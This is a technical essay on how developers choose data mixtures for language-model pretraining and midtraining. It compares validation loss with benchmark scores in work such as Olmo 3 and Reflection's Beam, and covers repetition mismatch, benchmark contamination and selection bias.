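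They simulated a project with five such changes that ended with 64 sources. Repeating the full search after each change took 832 proxy runs and improved average bits per byte by 12.2% over the natural proportions. Freezing took 216 runs and improved it by 11.6%. A full search with only 267 runs improved it by 10.8%, so freezing worked better when few runs were available.

Freezing works less well when a new source affects the same tasks as an old one. For example, adding code from GitHub changes how many web pages about software development the mixture should have. When Chen and colleagues also let the search readjust some of the old shares, the gain rose to 12.0% with 272 runs. Either way, the saving is small, because all 832 proxies together take less compute than one of the 1-billion-parameter test models.

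The simulation produced these mixtures:

| Source | Natural | Full search | Partly frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 79.9% | 53.1% | 33.6% |
| Academic PDFs | 15.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Code | 2.2% | 18.7% | 27.7% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.5% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Other papers and Wikipedia | 1.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% |

The two methods achieved nearly the same average gain, but their fitted mixtures differ considerably. PDFs about transportation make up 0.2% of one mixture and 6.9% of the other, the maximum allowed. There is no obvious reason such documents would help with these tasks, so the regression was probably fitting noise. The search provides good evidence for using more mathematics and code, but much weaker evidence for the exact shares.

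Mathematical pages also reached the four-epoch cap in both mixtures, at 13.6% of a 1-trillion-token run (four epochs of 34 billion tokens). When Chen and colleagues planned for 6 trillion tokens, the cap became six times tighter and the gain from the full search fell from 12.2% to 7.0%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how much mathematics and code a developer has. The test models trained on 100 billion tokens, too few to cover the mathematical pages once, so the results show how the cap changes the mixture but not whether four epochs do any harm. Chen and colleagues took the four-epoch limit from earlier work.

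### The mixture for Olmo 3

For the actual model, the team searched in three rounds. It first fitted the shares of the web topics and the main sources, then those of the programming languages within the code, and finally those of the topics in the PDFs, which were ready last. It trained about five proxies per source and allowed roughly four to seven epochs. Because the new web collection was unfinished, the team fitted the web topics on DCLM and assumed the result would carry over to the new collection.

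| Source | Share of available text | Share of mixture | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The search set the share of each web topic. Within each topic, the team used a quality classifier to select pages, repeating the best up to seven times and dropping the worst.

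The fitted web topics included much more science, mathematics and software development. On models of 1 billion parameters, they lowered the bits per byte of the correct answers by an average of 0.056 compared with the natural proportions, and by 0.209 on the task that gained most. Thirteen of the 54 tasks got worse, none by more than 0.035. In the code data, using more Python and less Java and Markdown brought modest gains on all but two programming benchmarks. The team's pretraining experiments stopped at this model size, so they don't show how much the mixture improved accuracy in the full-size models.

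### Real scores for midtraining

For midtraining, the team chose its mixture of 100 billion tokens by benchmark scores, without fitting a regression. By then, its partly trained models could solve some of the problems, so accuracy could distinguish between datasets. The main test suite includes multiple-choice questions, questions that require written answers, and coding problems for which the evaluators run the model's programs. The team set aside four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, and did not test Olmo 3 on them before release.

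The Olmo 3 team first ran short cooldown tests like OLMo 2's. A typical test used 5 billion tokens of a candidate source and 5 billion of web text, and the team compared the result with a cooldown on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. OLMo 2's short tests lacked this control. For mathematics, the team tried 25 sources in 80 tests and kept five of the sources, though it reported the mathematics gains relative to the checkpoint before the cooldown.

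Many sources helped one skill and harmed another. For example, multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from Reddit discussions raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 compared with the web-only control, but lowered GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2.

Promising sources then went into full 100-billion-token runs, in five rounds. The team also trained on two deliberately lopsided mixtures to see what the balance was worth:

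| Group of benchmarks | Mostly web and question answering | Mostly mathematics, code and reasoning | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| Multiple choice, other | 78.1 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| Written answers | 72.5 | 65.9 | 73.1 |
| Mathematics | 27.5 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
| Programming | 11.9 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| Filling gaps in code | 0.1 | 37.7 | 31.7 |

The final mixture gives up 3.5 points in mathematics and 4.4 in programming to avoid larger losses elsewhere. Its unweighted average over the six groups is only 0.8 points higher than that of the mixture with mostly mathematics, code and reasoning. A developer who cared more about programming could reasonably have chosen that mixture instead.

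The team also fine-tuned the models from these runs as assistants and tested them again. Between the first and third rounds, the average score before fine-tuning rose from 49.7 to 50.7, but the average afterwards barely changed, from 35.2 to 35.3. In the fifth round both improved, to 53.1 and 37.3. Microsoft had suggested choosing mixtures by scores after post-training, and the extra test is useful because a gain before fine-tuning may not carry over.

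Real scores can also mislead. When the instruction data contained the special markers that separate turns in a chat, the GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to zero. The model had started printing the markers in its answers, and the evaluation program mostly couldn't read those answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.0%.

The team also tried the web-topic ratios from the pretraining search on the web pages in the midtraining mixture, but dropped them because they did not improve on natural proportions. This is a weak test of the ratios, because those pages made up less than a quarter of the mixture and came only from the top tenth by quality, and the other sources already supplied plenty of mathematics and code. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that ratios fitted to small proxies will help in the final phase.

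### From a likelier answer to a right one

Chen and colleagues' search assumes that a mixture that makes correct answers more likely will also make the finished model more accurate. For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, break the path from likelihood to accuracy into steps:

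ln p(correct) → p(correct) → p(correct) / Σ p(option) → 1 if the correct option is the most likely, otherwise 0

They tested five model families on 12 benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely each of these quantities tracked training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a rank correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the probability was divided by the total for all options, that share fell to about 40%, and the correlations for accuracy were lower still. A smoother score based on squared errors did not restore the correlation lost in the division.

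The correlation falls because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of a few specific wrong options, which can rise or fall as a model improves. Suppose a model assigns 0.020 to "the heart", the correct answer, and 0.015 to "the lungs". A new mixture with more text about anatomy raises these to 0.040 and 0.050. The model now gets the question wrong, even though the correct answer takes one bit less to encode. That is a gain of 0.11 bits per byte over the answer's nine characters, twice the average gain from Olmo 3's web topics.

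How often this misleads a developer comparing mixtures is unclear. Schaeffer and colleagues compared models with different amounts of compute, not different data mixtures, and they looked at single questions, whose fluctuations partly cancel in an average over thousands. Experiments that varied the data give mixed evidence. Answer likelihood and accuracy disagreed about Roberts and colleagues' model trained only on rewritten pages. In DataDecide, likelihood predicted accuracy well on several benchmarks but not in mathematics.

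Olmo 3's scaling analysis covered 25 small models from the OLMo 2 project and 70 other open models, with training compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations. Bits per byte on correct answers already distinguished models at the size used in the small data experiments, while even the largest models still had room to improve on the accuracy tests. This justifies using bits per byte for small proxy models and accuracy for midtraining. But the analysis doesn't settle whether the two measures rank mixtures the same way at equal compute. Extra compute generally improves both, so they would agree across these models even if they ranked mixtures differently.

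Mathematics and programming problems have no list of wrong options, but the likelihood of one reference solution is also an imperfect guide to a model's ability, because the model may write a correct program that looks nothing like the reference.

For multiple-choice tasks, a developer could include the wrong options in the target. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of the wrong options and the correct answer vary together as compute grows, and suggest that those of the wrong options might be predictable too. With very small proxies, though, including them could make the search worse, because measures that penalised wrong answers helped in DataDecide only when the proxy was close to the target model's size.

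## Beam and the case for keeping validation loss

Olmo 3's developers switched from judging small proxy models on ordinary held-out text to judging them on the answers to benchmark questions. In 2026 the company Reflection trained a much larger model, Beam, and kept ordinary validation loss as its main guide to the pretraining mixture. Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active per token, and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a change to the mixture first had to improve validation loss, measured mainly on the company's own collections of code and web text. Reflection then used benchmarks to check that the change had done no harm. It did not also search for a mixture by benchmark score, so Beam is an example of using loss at this scale, not a test of which signal is better.

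### A ladder of models

Reflection tested each change on a "ladder" of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter. Testing at several sizes lets a developer see whether a change's benefit shrinks as models grow, which isn't possible with a single small model.

These proxies are far larger than those for RegMix or Olmo 3. Reflection found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters. If the ladder used Beam's ratio of about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, its 6-billion-parameter model took roughly 7% of Beam's pretraining compute. With proxies this large, a team can test a few carefully chosen changes, but not hundreds of random mixtures.

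For each validation set, Reflection fitted a curve to the losses of the unchanged baseline models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, a is a positive constant, b is negative, and c is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. To judge a change, the team worked out how much compute the baseline would need to reach the new loss L, then divided by the compute the new run had actually used:

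compute efficiency = (1/C) · ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

A value above 1 means the change saves compute. Reflection accepted a change if it reliably raised this number across the ladder without making training unstable or hurting benchmark scores. Occasionally the team trained the next larger model with many proposed changes at once, since two changes that help separately may not help together.

Reflection does not publish a, b or c, so the following numbers are invented. Let b be −0.05 and the floor 0.400 bits per byte. At some budget the baseline reaches 0.800, and a new mixture reaches 0.796 with the same compute. The part of the loss above the floor has fallen from 0.400 to 0.396, or by 1%, and the compute efficiency is

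(0.396 / 0.400)^(−20) = 1.22

The baseline would need 22% more compute to do as well. Reflection treats changes of less than 5% in compute efficiency as noise. With these numbers, a 5% gain corresponds to a 0.24% reduction in the loss above the floor, or about 0.001 bits per byte.

The conversion depends heavily on the fitted curve. With b = −0.10, the same 1% cut would be worth 11% more compute instead of 22%. Keeping b at −0.05 but setting the floor to 0.500 would make it worth 31%. A flat curve makes a tiny improvement look valuable and magnifies random errors in the loss by the same factor.

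### Too small for most benchmarks to detect

If a benchmark score rises by three points whenever compute doubles, a 5% compute saving raises the score by about 0.2 points. For two models that each answer about 60% of the questions correctly, with results that correlate at 0.5, a test would need more than 200,000 questions for a 0.2-point difference to equal two standard errors. Even the 22% saving, a gain of 0.9 points, would require about 13,000 questions, several times as many as most benchmarks have.

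Extra questions don't remove the differences between training runs. *ReScraper* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning web pages, trained a 400-million-parameter model on the same corpus with five random seeds. The average benchmark score was 0.154, with a standard deviation of 0.0039, so two runs on equally good data would typically differ by 3 or 4% of the score. Single runs can still detect a large improvement. Five runs on text from a rival cleaning method averaged 0.142, and the best of them scored below the worst of the first five.

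Loss varies less between seeds, but it is still noisy. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) trained ten configurations of a 1.17-billion-parameter model with three seeds each. The losses for each configuration differed by at most 0.0085, or about 0.24%. Three runs may understate the true range, as *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) warns about its own three repeats of a trillion-token run. In the invented example, a variation of 0.24% would be enough to produce an apparent compute saving of more than 5%, so it makes sense that Reflection wanted to see a gain on several rungs of the ladder.

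Because benchmarks are so imprecise, Reflection's check on them offers only limited protection. It would catch a change that badly hurt mathematics performance, but could easily miss one that lowered loss and reduced accuracy by half a point.

### The mixture Reflection chose

| Source | Share of training tokens | Unique tokens | Average epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 35.0% | 5.5 trillion | 1.5 |
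| Web pages in other languages | 5.0% | 1.7 trillion | 0.7 |
| Code | 35.5% | 3.6 trillion | 2.3 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 23.9% | 2.7 trillion | 2.1 |
| Other | 0.7% | 0.2 trillion | 0.8 |

Code has about five times the share it had in Olmo 3's pretraining mixture. The large share is unsurprising, because Reflection wanted a model for programming and for long tasks with software tools, and its held-out text included plenty of code. But the company doesn't report which other shares it tried or how they scored. It also doesn't explain what it did when a change lowered the loss on code but raised it on web pages, and that trade-off determines the share of each. The two web shares are exactly 35% and 5%, which suggests that someone set them by hand.

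The ladder results it does publish concern which English web pages to use. Reflection sorted the pages by quality with its own classifier and divided them into 20 tiers. Averaged over the ladder, selecting pages with this classifier was 35% more compute-efficient on general web text than selecting them with DCLM's. Loss on code and scientific text served as a control, since only the web pages had changed. Repeating the better tiers more often, up to about twice, improved compute efficiency by another 10% over using every retained tier equally. If b were −0.05, that 10% would cut the loss above the floor by less than half a percent.

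The smallest models did best with the top three tiers and the largest with the top six, but loss did not settle how many to keep for Beam. Beam's run was much longer than any of these tests, so Reflection kept nine, reasonably guessing that the trend would continue.

### Short runs and scarce text

Small runs lead to the wrong choice of mixture partly because they repeat data less than long runs do. With the same shares, a long run may go through a small source many times, while a short run might not finish it once. Every token of the source is then new to the small model, which makes the source look more valuable than it will be in a longer run. This error is called repetition mismatch.

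The code data shows how much repetition can differ between a small model and Beam. A model with 1 billion active parameters, trained at Beam's ratio of tokens to parameters, would train on about 1 trillion tokens, 361 billion of them code. Reflection has 3.6 trillion unique tokens of code, so the small model would train on a tenth of them once, while Beam trained on all of them 2.3 times. To correct this, Reflection shrinks every source in proportion to the length of the run, a method it calls data-limited subsampling. The small model then gets only 156 billion unique tokens of code and also repeats them 2.3 times. Each larger model gets all the documents used for the next smaller one plus additional text, rather than a different random sample.

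Zhou and colleagues measured how much this matters. They mixed 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with web pages, which they had in abundance, and set the full run at 3.74 billion tokens. For five lengths of run, they searched for the share of Wikipedia text that gave the lowest loss on held-out Wikipedia articles. They did this once with all the articles available at every length and once with the data cut in proportion. For the model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best shares were:

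| Training tokens | Best Wikipedia share, all articles | Best Wikipedia share, articles cut in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 billion | 100% | 5% |
| 0.47 billion | 70% | 5% |
| 0.94 billion | 30% | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 15% |
| 3.74 billion (full run) | 15% | 15% |

The shortest run is a sixteenth the length of the full run. Training only on Wikipedia would take two passes through it in the shortest run and 32 in the full run. The best Wikipedia share in the full run is 15%, or about five passes. A developer who copied the best share from the shortest run would miss this by 85 percentage points. When the set of Wikipedia articles is also cut to a sixteenth, a run of the same short length misses by only 10 points. With medical abstracts in place of Wikipedia, the errors were 70 points without the cut and 15 with it.

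This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of subsampling, because a careful developer would notice the trend over several short runs. When Zhou and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best repetition counts at the two shortest lengths and extended it to the full run, the error without subsampling fell to 0.09, as good as using a single length with subsampling. For each mixture tested, the two lengths take 19% of the full run's tokens and the single length takes 6%. With three or four lengths, the method without subsampling was clearly better (errors of 0.05 and 0.01, against 0.22 and 0.11), but those tests take 44% and 94% of the full run's tokens. Subsampling therefore reaches an error of about 0.1 with about a third of the tokens, but it doesn't help a developer who has enough compute for long tests.

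Subsampling also failed on the smallest model, which has 30 million parameters. The error from a single length was 0.55 with subsampling and 0.25 without. In the full run, this model did best with about 24 epochs of the Wikipedia articles. A sixteenth of the articles is only 7 million tokens, and repeating so little text 24 times poorly approximates repeating the whole collection 24 times. Subsampling keeps the number of epochs constant but reduces the variety of the text, which seems to hurt small models more.

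With three sources, a single length was no longer enough, even for a larger model. At 757 million parameters, using one length led to a recommendation of 85% web pages when the best share was 65%, but adding a second length gave the right mixture. Beam's five categories contain many more than three datasets.

In all these experiments, the best mixture is the one with the lowest loss on held-out Wikipedia or medical text. Zhou and colleagues left out loss on web pages and did not test benchmarks. They found that short runs with matched repetition can predict the outcome of a long run, as measured by loss. It is unknown whether such runs would also identify the mixture with the best few-shot scores.

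### When the model grows too

Zhou and colleagues used the same model for the short and the long runs. On Reflection's ladder, the model also grows as the runs get longer, and the best number of epochs may depend on the model's size.

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found that the best number of passes over a data source can depend heavily on model size. They fixed a source of 100 million tokens at 80% of the training text and varied the number of passes over it, so more passes also meant a longer run. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, a model with 50 million parameters had lower loss after 16 passes than after eight. With 520 million parameters, eight passes were better by about 0.5 nats, a very large difference, and took half the training. On medical and legal text, reusing the best number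 of passes from an 80-million-parameter model would have left the larger model's loss 0.85 and 2.49 nats, respectively, above the best they measured for it.

In those experiments the larger models got no more data than the small ones. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, increased the number of tokens in proportion to the parameters, as Reflection's ladder does, and found the opposite trend, with the best number of passes rising slightly with model size. If that holds for Beam, an amount of repetition that does no harm on a small rung should also be safe in the full run.

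The best number of passes also depends on the type of text. Held-out loss was lowest after five or six passes through mathematics, four or five through code, and three or four through encyclopedia articles or medical text. Developers often use four epochs as a general limit, but *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) points out that this number comes from experiments that repeated an entire dataset. In a mixture, only the scarce sources repeat, while the others keep supplying new text.

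Beam's averages of 1.5 to 2.3 epochs look low by comparison, but averages can hide much higher numbers for single datasets, and Reflection says it repeated some of them many times. Beam may also tolerate less repetition than most of Li and colleagues' runs suggest, because its learning rate fell for almost the whole of pretraining. Li and colleagues mostly held the learning rate constant, and when they lowered it from early in the run, their models tolerated fewer passes before the loss rose.

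### Benchmarks don't avoid the problem

Repetition mismatch comes from the small model's training data, so scoring the model on benchmarks instead of by loss doesn't remove the error. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on a large Chinese model, describes a careful benchmark-based search that had this problem. The developers measured the likelihood of the answer as a share of the total for all the options, and they calculated how many questions they needed to detect a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. They still concluded that test runs with the final mixture shares could not show the effect of repetition, so they cut down their sources to match the repetition in the full run. Low-quality text then did substantially worse after more than two passes, while high-quality text remained useful for up to four. They report that the results agreed better with much larger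 runs, but give no figures.

In *Maximize Your Data's Potential*, Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA planned for 15 trillion training tokens and cut every source to a fifteenth of its size for tests on 1 trillion. They then extended a test to 1.7 trillion tokens without adding data, which increased the repetition. With the original shares, the average benchmark score was 53.3. When they limited sources such as mathematics and instruction-style text to eight passes, the average was 54.5, and MMLU rose from 56.6 to 59.9. Other text replaced what they removed, so the gain may not come entirely from less repetition. But the mixture chosen on benchmarks at one length was clearly not the best at a length only 70% greater. For Phi-4's synthetic text, repetition apparently rose about tenfold between the test runs and the final run.

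Feng and colleagues also combined the two signals sensibly. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on five mixtures for the first part of training and dropped two after about 250 billion tokens, because their validation loss was more than 2% above the best mixture's. The other three were within 1% of each other, and the team chose among them by benchmark scores. This approach uses loss to rule out bad candidates with less compute, then uses benchmarks to compare the close ones on abilities that developers care about. However, its reliability depends on the held-out text. The two rejected mixtures had the least code of the five, so a validation set with a lot of code would have counted against them whatever their other strengths. Feng and colleagues stopped those runs early, so nobody knows how the finished models would have scored.

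### Midtraining without the ladder

Reflection changed its method for midtraining. The first stage used 850 billion tokens, and a second stage of 100 billion taught the model to handle very long documents. Many of the new datasets were small, so the team tested each one in a short run on a smaller model, much like the short cooldown tests for Llama 3 and OLMo 2. In each test, half of the text came from the new source and half from the mixture used in the last large run. The team judged the source by its effect on training dynamics and downstream performance. Loss was still useful for finding bad data, because sudden spikes led the team to batches with corrupted or badly formatted text.

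The final mixture for the first stage was 90% new data: 45% programming and other coding skills, 30% science and mathematics, and 15% general knowledge. For the other 10%, Reflection kept high-quality pretraining text so that the model would not forget what it had already learned. Other models had written much of the new data as exercises, tutorials and discussions based on papers, textbooks and code repositories. As in Marin's first cooldown, loss on ordinary web pages would probably be a poor guide to such a change of style, though Reflection doesn't give this as its reason.

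Like OLMo 2's short tests, these tests provide little information about how much of each source to include. They may also repeat data a different number of times than full training would. For example, a hypothetical dataset of 1 billion tokens would repeat ten times if it filled half of a 20-billion-token test, but about four times if it made up 0.5% of the full first stage. Reflection describes subsampling for its pretraining ladder, but not for these tests.

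It did search directly for the shares in the second stage, by trying a grid of mixtures. More long documents improved the long-context benchmarks but often lowered other scores. The chosen compromise was 50% natural long documents, 15% synthetic ones and 35% text from the earlier stages.

Reflection publishes no scores for the individual sources or for the mixtures it rejected, so outsiders can't check the 90/10 split any better than the pretraining shares. The midtrained model is strong in the areas with the most new data. It scored 63.7% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, while the best of three comparable base models scored 11.5%. On MMLU-Pro it scored 72.6%, while Nemotron 3 Ultra, a base model of similar size, scored 79.1%. Reflection measured both scores after training the model on 850 billion tokens of exercises, code and tutorials, so readers can learn very little from them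 about how well validation loss worked for choosing the pretraining mixture.

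## Whether few-shot gains last

Beam's benchmark scores partly reflect training on similar tasks, and the same may be true of any mixture that a developer picks by few-shot score. The mixture may score highest only because it contains more text formatted like the test, or even some of the test questions. Developers fine-tune nearly every model before people use it, so a lead that comes from training on similar tasks may disappear once models trained on the other mixtures get the same training.

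### The same fine-tuning for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much of the apparent progress of newer models came from "training on the test task". They define this as using knowledge of an evaluation during training, even if none of the test's questions are in the data. A developer can do this by adding instruction-style text or by rewriting documents as questions and answers. They also count choosing a data mixture by its benchmark scores, and give Llama 3 and Google's Gemma as examples.

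They took 56 base models (pretrained models without fine-tuning), with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. From about then on, developers' technical reports began to mention these practices. To compare the groups at equal training compute, they fitted

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

where C is the training compute, r the score from guessing, and c the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

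Then they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data and refitted the formula. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. Three passes over either set take very little compute compared with pretraining.

| Lead of the newer models, in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.3 | 19.1 |
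| After the same fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |

More than 90% of the lead disappeared on both tests, and what remained was not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, and some rose from chance to more than ten points above it.

These models differ in many ways besides task practice, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created a lead deliberately. They fine-tuned copies of the older models for one pass over the same data, and the copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, which cut the lead to 0.6 points on each test. Fine-tuning both groups can therefore remove an advantage that comes from practice.

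Showing that the method preserves other advantages is harder. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026) cites earlier evidence that large fine-tuning sets erase the benefits of good pretraining data, and 600,000 problems is a large set. But scores still rose steadily with compute, so the fine-tuning clearly didn't erase every difference.

The result can also depend on which data the researchers use for fine-tuning. When Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, its accuracy on 500 problems from MATH varied by more than 16 points. They propose using reinforcement learning instead, first on a single question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions, where the model's most frequent answer counts as correct.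 They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions initially scored 27 points higher than the base model on average, but the gap nearly vanished once all the models had received the same treatment. One version, trained on solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead.

### Practice on the format and leaked questions

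A model's score can rise through contamination, where test questions or close copies of them are in the training data, or through practice on the format, where the model has trained on other questions of the same kind. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues distinguished the two by changing the format while keeping the questions.

Newer models had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which evaluators usually score by comparing answer texts. When the researchers listed the options under letters, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, the lead shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8 when they compared answer texts instead of letters.

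Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably better at choosing among lettered options and did not necessarily know more. This argument isn't conclusive, because memorising questions may help mainly in the format the model saw. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, for example, had trained on leaked GSM8K questions and still did badly when the prompt used a different format.

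Removing leaked questions is straightforward in principle but difficult in practice. Searching for identical strings misses paraphrases, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes, and also misses datasets derived from a benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses a more thorough check, comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Ordinary practice on a benchmark's format passes all such checks because it doesn't copy any questions. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) accordingly treats overtraining on a task as a separate source of inflated scores.

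It is debatable whether format practice is a fault, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider it one. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, the organisers did not ban the practice, and athletes came to see it as good training. People use language models largely by asking them questions, so a mixture that makes a model better at answering improves something they want.

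*FineInstructions* (2026) offers some support for this reply. Its 1.8-billion-parameter models were pretrained on instructions and answers that a program had generated from ordinary documents. They did better than conventionally pretrained models on a test of knowledge and on two tests of open-ended answers. Training on two rival corpora that closely imitated the format of benchmark questions improved the knowledge score by only 0 to 2%. Models trained on a wide range of instructions therefore seem to learn more than the format of a test.

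The reply is less convincing for skills that fine-tuning teaches with little data. Users rarely need a model to pick a letter from A to D, and the multiple-choice set that nearly closed the MMLU gap contains only 30 million tokens. By comparison, about 40 billion tokens of Marin's second cooldown came from FLAN. If fine-tuning will teach the format anyway, replacing those tokens with mathematics or code might help more.

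### The luck of the winner

Choosing on benchmarks creates another problem even if the data are clean and the format doesn't matter. Suppose a developer compares 20 mixtures that are all equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The average error is zero, but the developer picks the highest score, which probably has a large positive error. Its expected size is

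∫ x · 20 · φ(x) · Φ(x)¹⁹ dx ≈ 1.87

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x)¹⁹ is the probability that the other 19 errors are all smaller than x. The winner therefore looks about 1.9 points better than it is. The exaggeration grows with the number of candidates, though more and more slowly:

| Equally good mixtures | Expected exaggeration of the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 points |
| 5 | 1.16 points |
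| 10 | 1.54 points |
| 20 | 1.87 points |
| 100 | 2.51 points |

Only errors that differ between mixtures affect the choice. A test that happens to be easy, for example, raises every candidate's score equally.

The search is still useful despite this selection bias. Suppose the mixtures' true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of one point, the same as the error. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2 points, and the best of 20 is on average 1.87 × √2 = 2.6 points above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to this variation, so choosing the winner improves true quality by 1.3 points on average, half the gain the developer would report.

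The remedy is to choose the mixture using one set of benchmarks and report results on another. Errors on the second set did not affect the choice, so they are as likely to lower the winner's score as to raise it. The OLMo 2 team set aside most of GSM8K's questions for this purpose, and the Olmo 3 team set aside four whole benchmarks. Unused questions from the same benchmark correct for luck on particular questions, but not for practice with the format, which they share. Setting aside whole benchmarks, preferably in a different format, is therefore a better safeguard.

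A held-out benchmark also doesn't correct for luck in training. If the winning proxy run had a favourable random seed, that model really is better and will do well on held-out tests too, but the advantage from the seed won't carry over to the full-scale run. A team can detect this only by training the winning mixture again with a new seed. Held-out tests become less reliable with reuse, because a team that checks the scores after every round and changes the mixture in response is using them for selection. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated use of the same held-out set as one way for information about a test to reach the model.

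Searches by validation loss have the same bias, as Olmix's search did without its penalty, but usually on a smaller scale.

### Which scores survive fine-tuning

Even a real lead before fine-tuning is useful only if it lasts. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, tested this on nine mixtures, which is closer to a developer's problem than comparing finished models from different companies. They paired each of three web sources (RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM) with three sets of proportions, ranging from 65% web pages and 25% code to 25% web pages and 45% code. Curated sources such as Wikipedia made up the rest. They pretrained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on each mixture, then put every model through supervised fine-tuning (further training on example instructions with good answers) on the same dataset, Tulu 2.

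For each of 20 benchmarks, they correlated the nine mixtures' accuracy before fine-tuning with their accuracy afterwards. A selection of the results:

| Benchmark | Correlation, 240 million | Correlation, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| BoolQ | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | −0.34 | 0.53 |
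| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | −0.31 | 0.32 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | −0.07 | −0.43 |
| Mean of all 20 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.59 means about 70% of pairs of mixtures keep their order, and 0.49 means about 66%. A developer who compares mixtures on a typical benchmark before fine-tuning can therefore expect nearly a third of the pairs to change order afterward.

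With only nine mixtures, the correlations are uncertain. A rough 95% interval for a correlation of 0.59 runs from −0.12 to 0.90, and the interval for WiC's −0.43 also includes zero. Measurement error also tends to lower the correlations. If the mixtures' true scores vary about as much as the errors do, and the errors before and after fine-tuning are independent, the correlation would be only about 0.5 even if the true differences between mixtures persisted perfectly. Some of the apparent reshuffling is therefore probably measurement error.

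HellaSwag is the clear exception, with an interval of about 0.95 to 1.00, but that doesn't make it a good test to select on alone. Its scores fell as the share of code rose, so selecting on it would favour the mixture with the least code. Fan and colleagues also found that mixtures that raised scores on one common-sense test often did worse on others. They didn't test mathematics or programming, or have any model write out an answer, so the study provides little evidence about the skills that midtraining usually targets.

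The effect of a dataset also depends on model size. Before fine-tuning, 240-million-parameter models pretrained on FineWeb-Edu scored 5.0 points higher on sentence-inference tests such as MNLI than those pretrained on RefinedWeb, but 1-billion-parameter models scored 4.4 points lower. This reversal weakened after fine-tuning but persisted, so fine-tuning a small proxy model would still have favored the wrong dataset for the larger one.

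Validation loss appears to predict scores after fine-tuning better than few-shot benchmarks do. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. This raised the average Kendall rank correlation between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks on average ordered about 88% of model pairs the same way, up from 76%. For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted benchmark performance afterwards.

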